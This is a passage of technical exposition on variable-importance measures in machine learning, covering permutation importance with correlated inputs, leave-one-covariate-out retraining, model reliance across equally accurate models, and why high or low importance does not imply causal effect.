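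When inputs are correlated, permutation importance is no longer proportional to the total index. Bénard and colleagues show that its large-sample limit then has three terms. For f = x1, where x1 has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with x2, the permutation importance of x1 is 2. This is the sum of 0.36 from the ordinary total index, 1 from a total index that ignores the correlation, and 0.64 from a term with no clear interpretation. Dropping x1 and predicting from x2 would raise the squared error by only 0.36.

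#### Retraining and other models

To measure directly how much accuracy an input adds, one retrains the model without it and compares the errors. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this quantity LOCO (for "leave out covariates") and show that in theory it equals the numerator of the total index of the true regression function, even for correlated inputs. They prefer a rescaled version to Shapley values because it is simpler and has a clear meaning. A total index computed on a fitted model estimates the accuracy gain only as well as the model approximates the true function.

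Equally accurate models may depend on different inputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures a model's reliance on an input as the model's error after shuffling that input's values divided by its error before. The paper then reports the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict almost equally well. When this range is wide, an input's importance in any one model reflects the choice of model as much as the data.

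### Causation

A high importance score does not mean that changing the input in the real world would change the outcome. A weather model may depend heavily on a barometer reading, which would then rank high on all three measures, but moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

A variable with low importance can still have a causal effect on the outcome. In the chain from *MinShap*, x1 causes x2, x2 causes x3 and x3 causes the outcome. The best model is f = x3, so the total index, partial-dependence importance and marginal SHAP importance of x1 are all zero. Yet raising x1 by one unit in the real world would raise the outcome by one unit, through x2 and x3. An analyst deciding which variable to change could therefore discard the one that is easiest to change, because a better predictor is closer to the outcome in the chain.

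Fisher and colleagues connect importance to causation in the special case of an input with two values, such as treated and untreated. They express model reliance in terms of the treatment's causal effects in people with the same other characteristics. This causal interpretation requires that no unmeasured factor influence both the treatment and the outcome, and no computation on f can check this.
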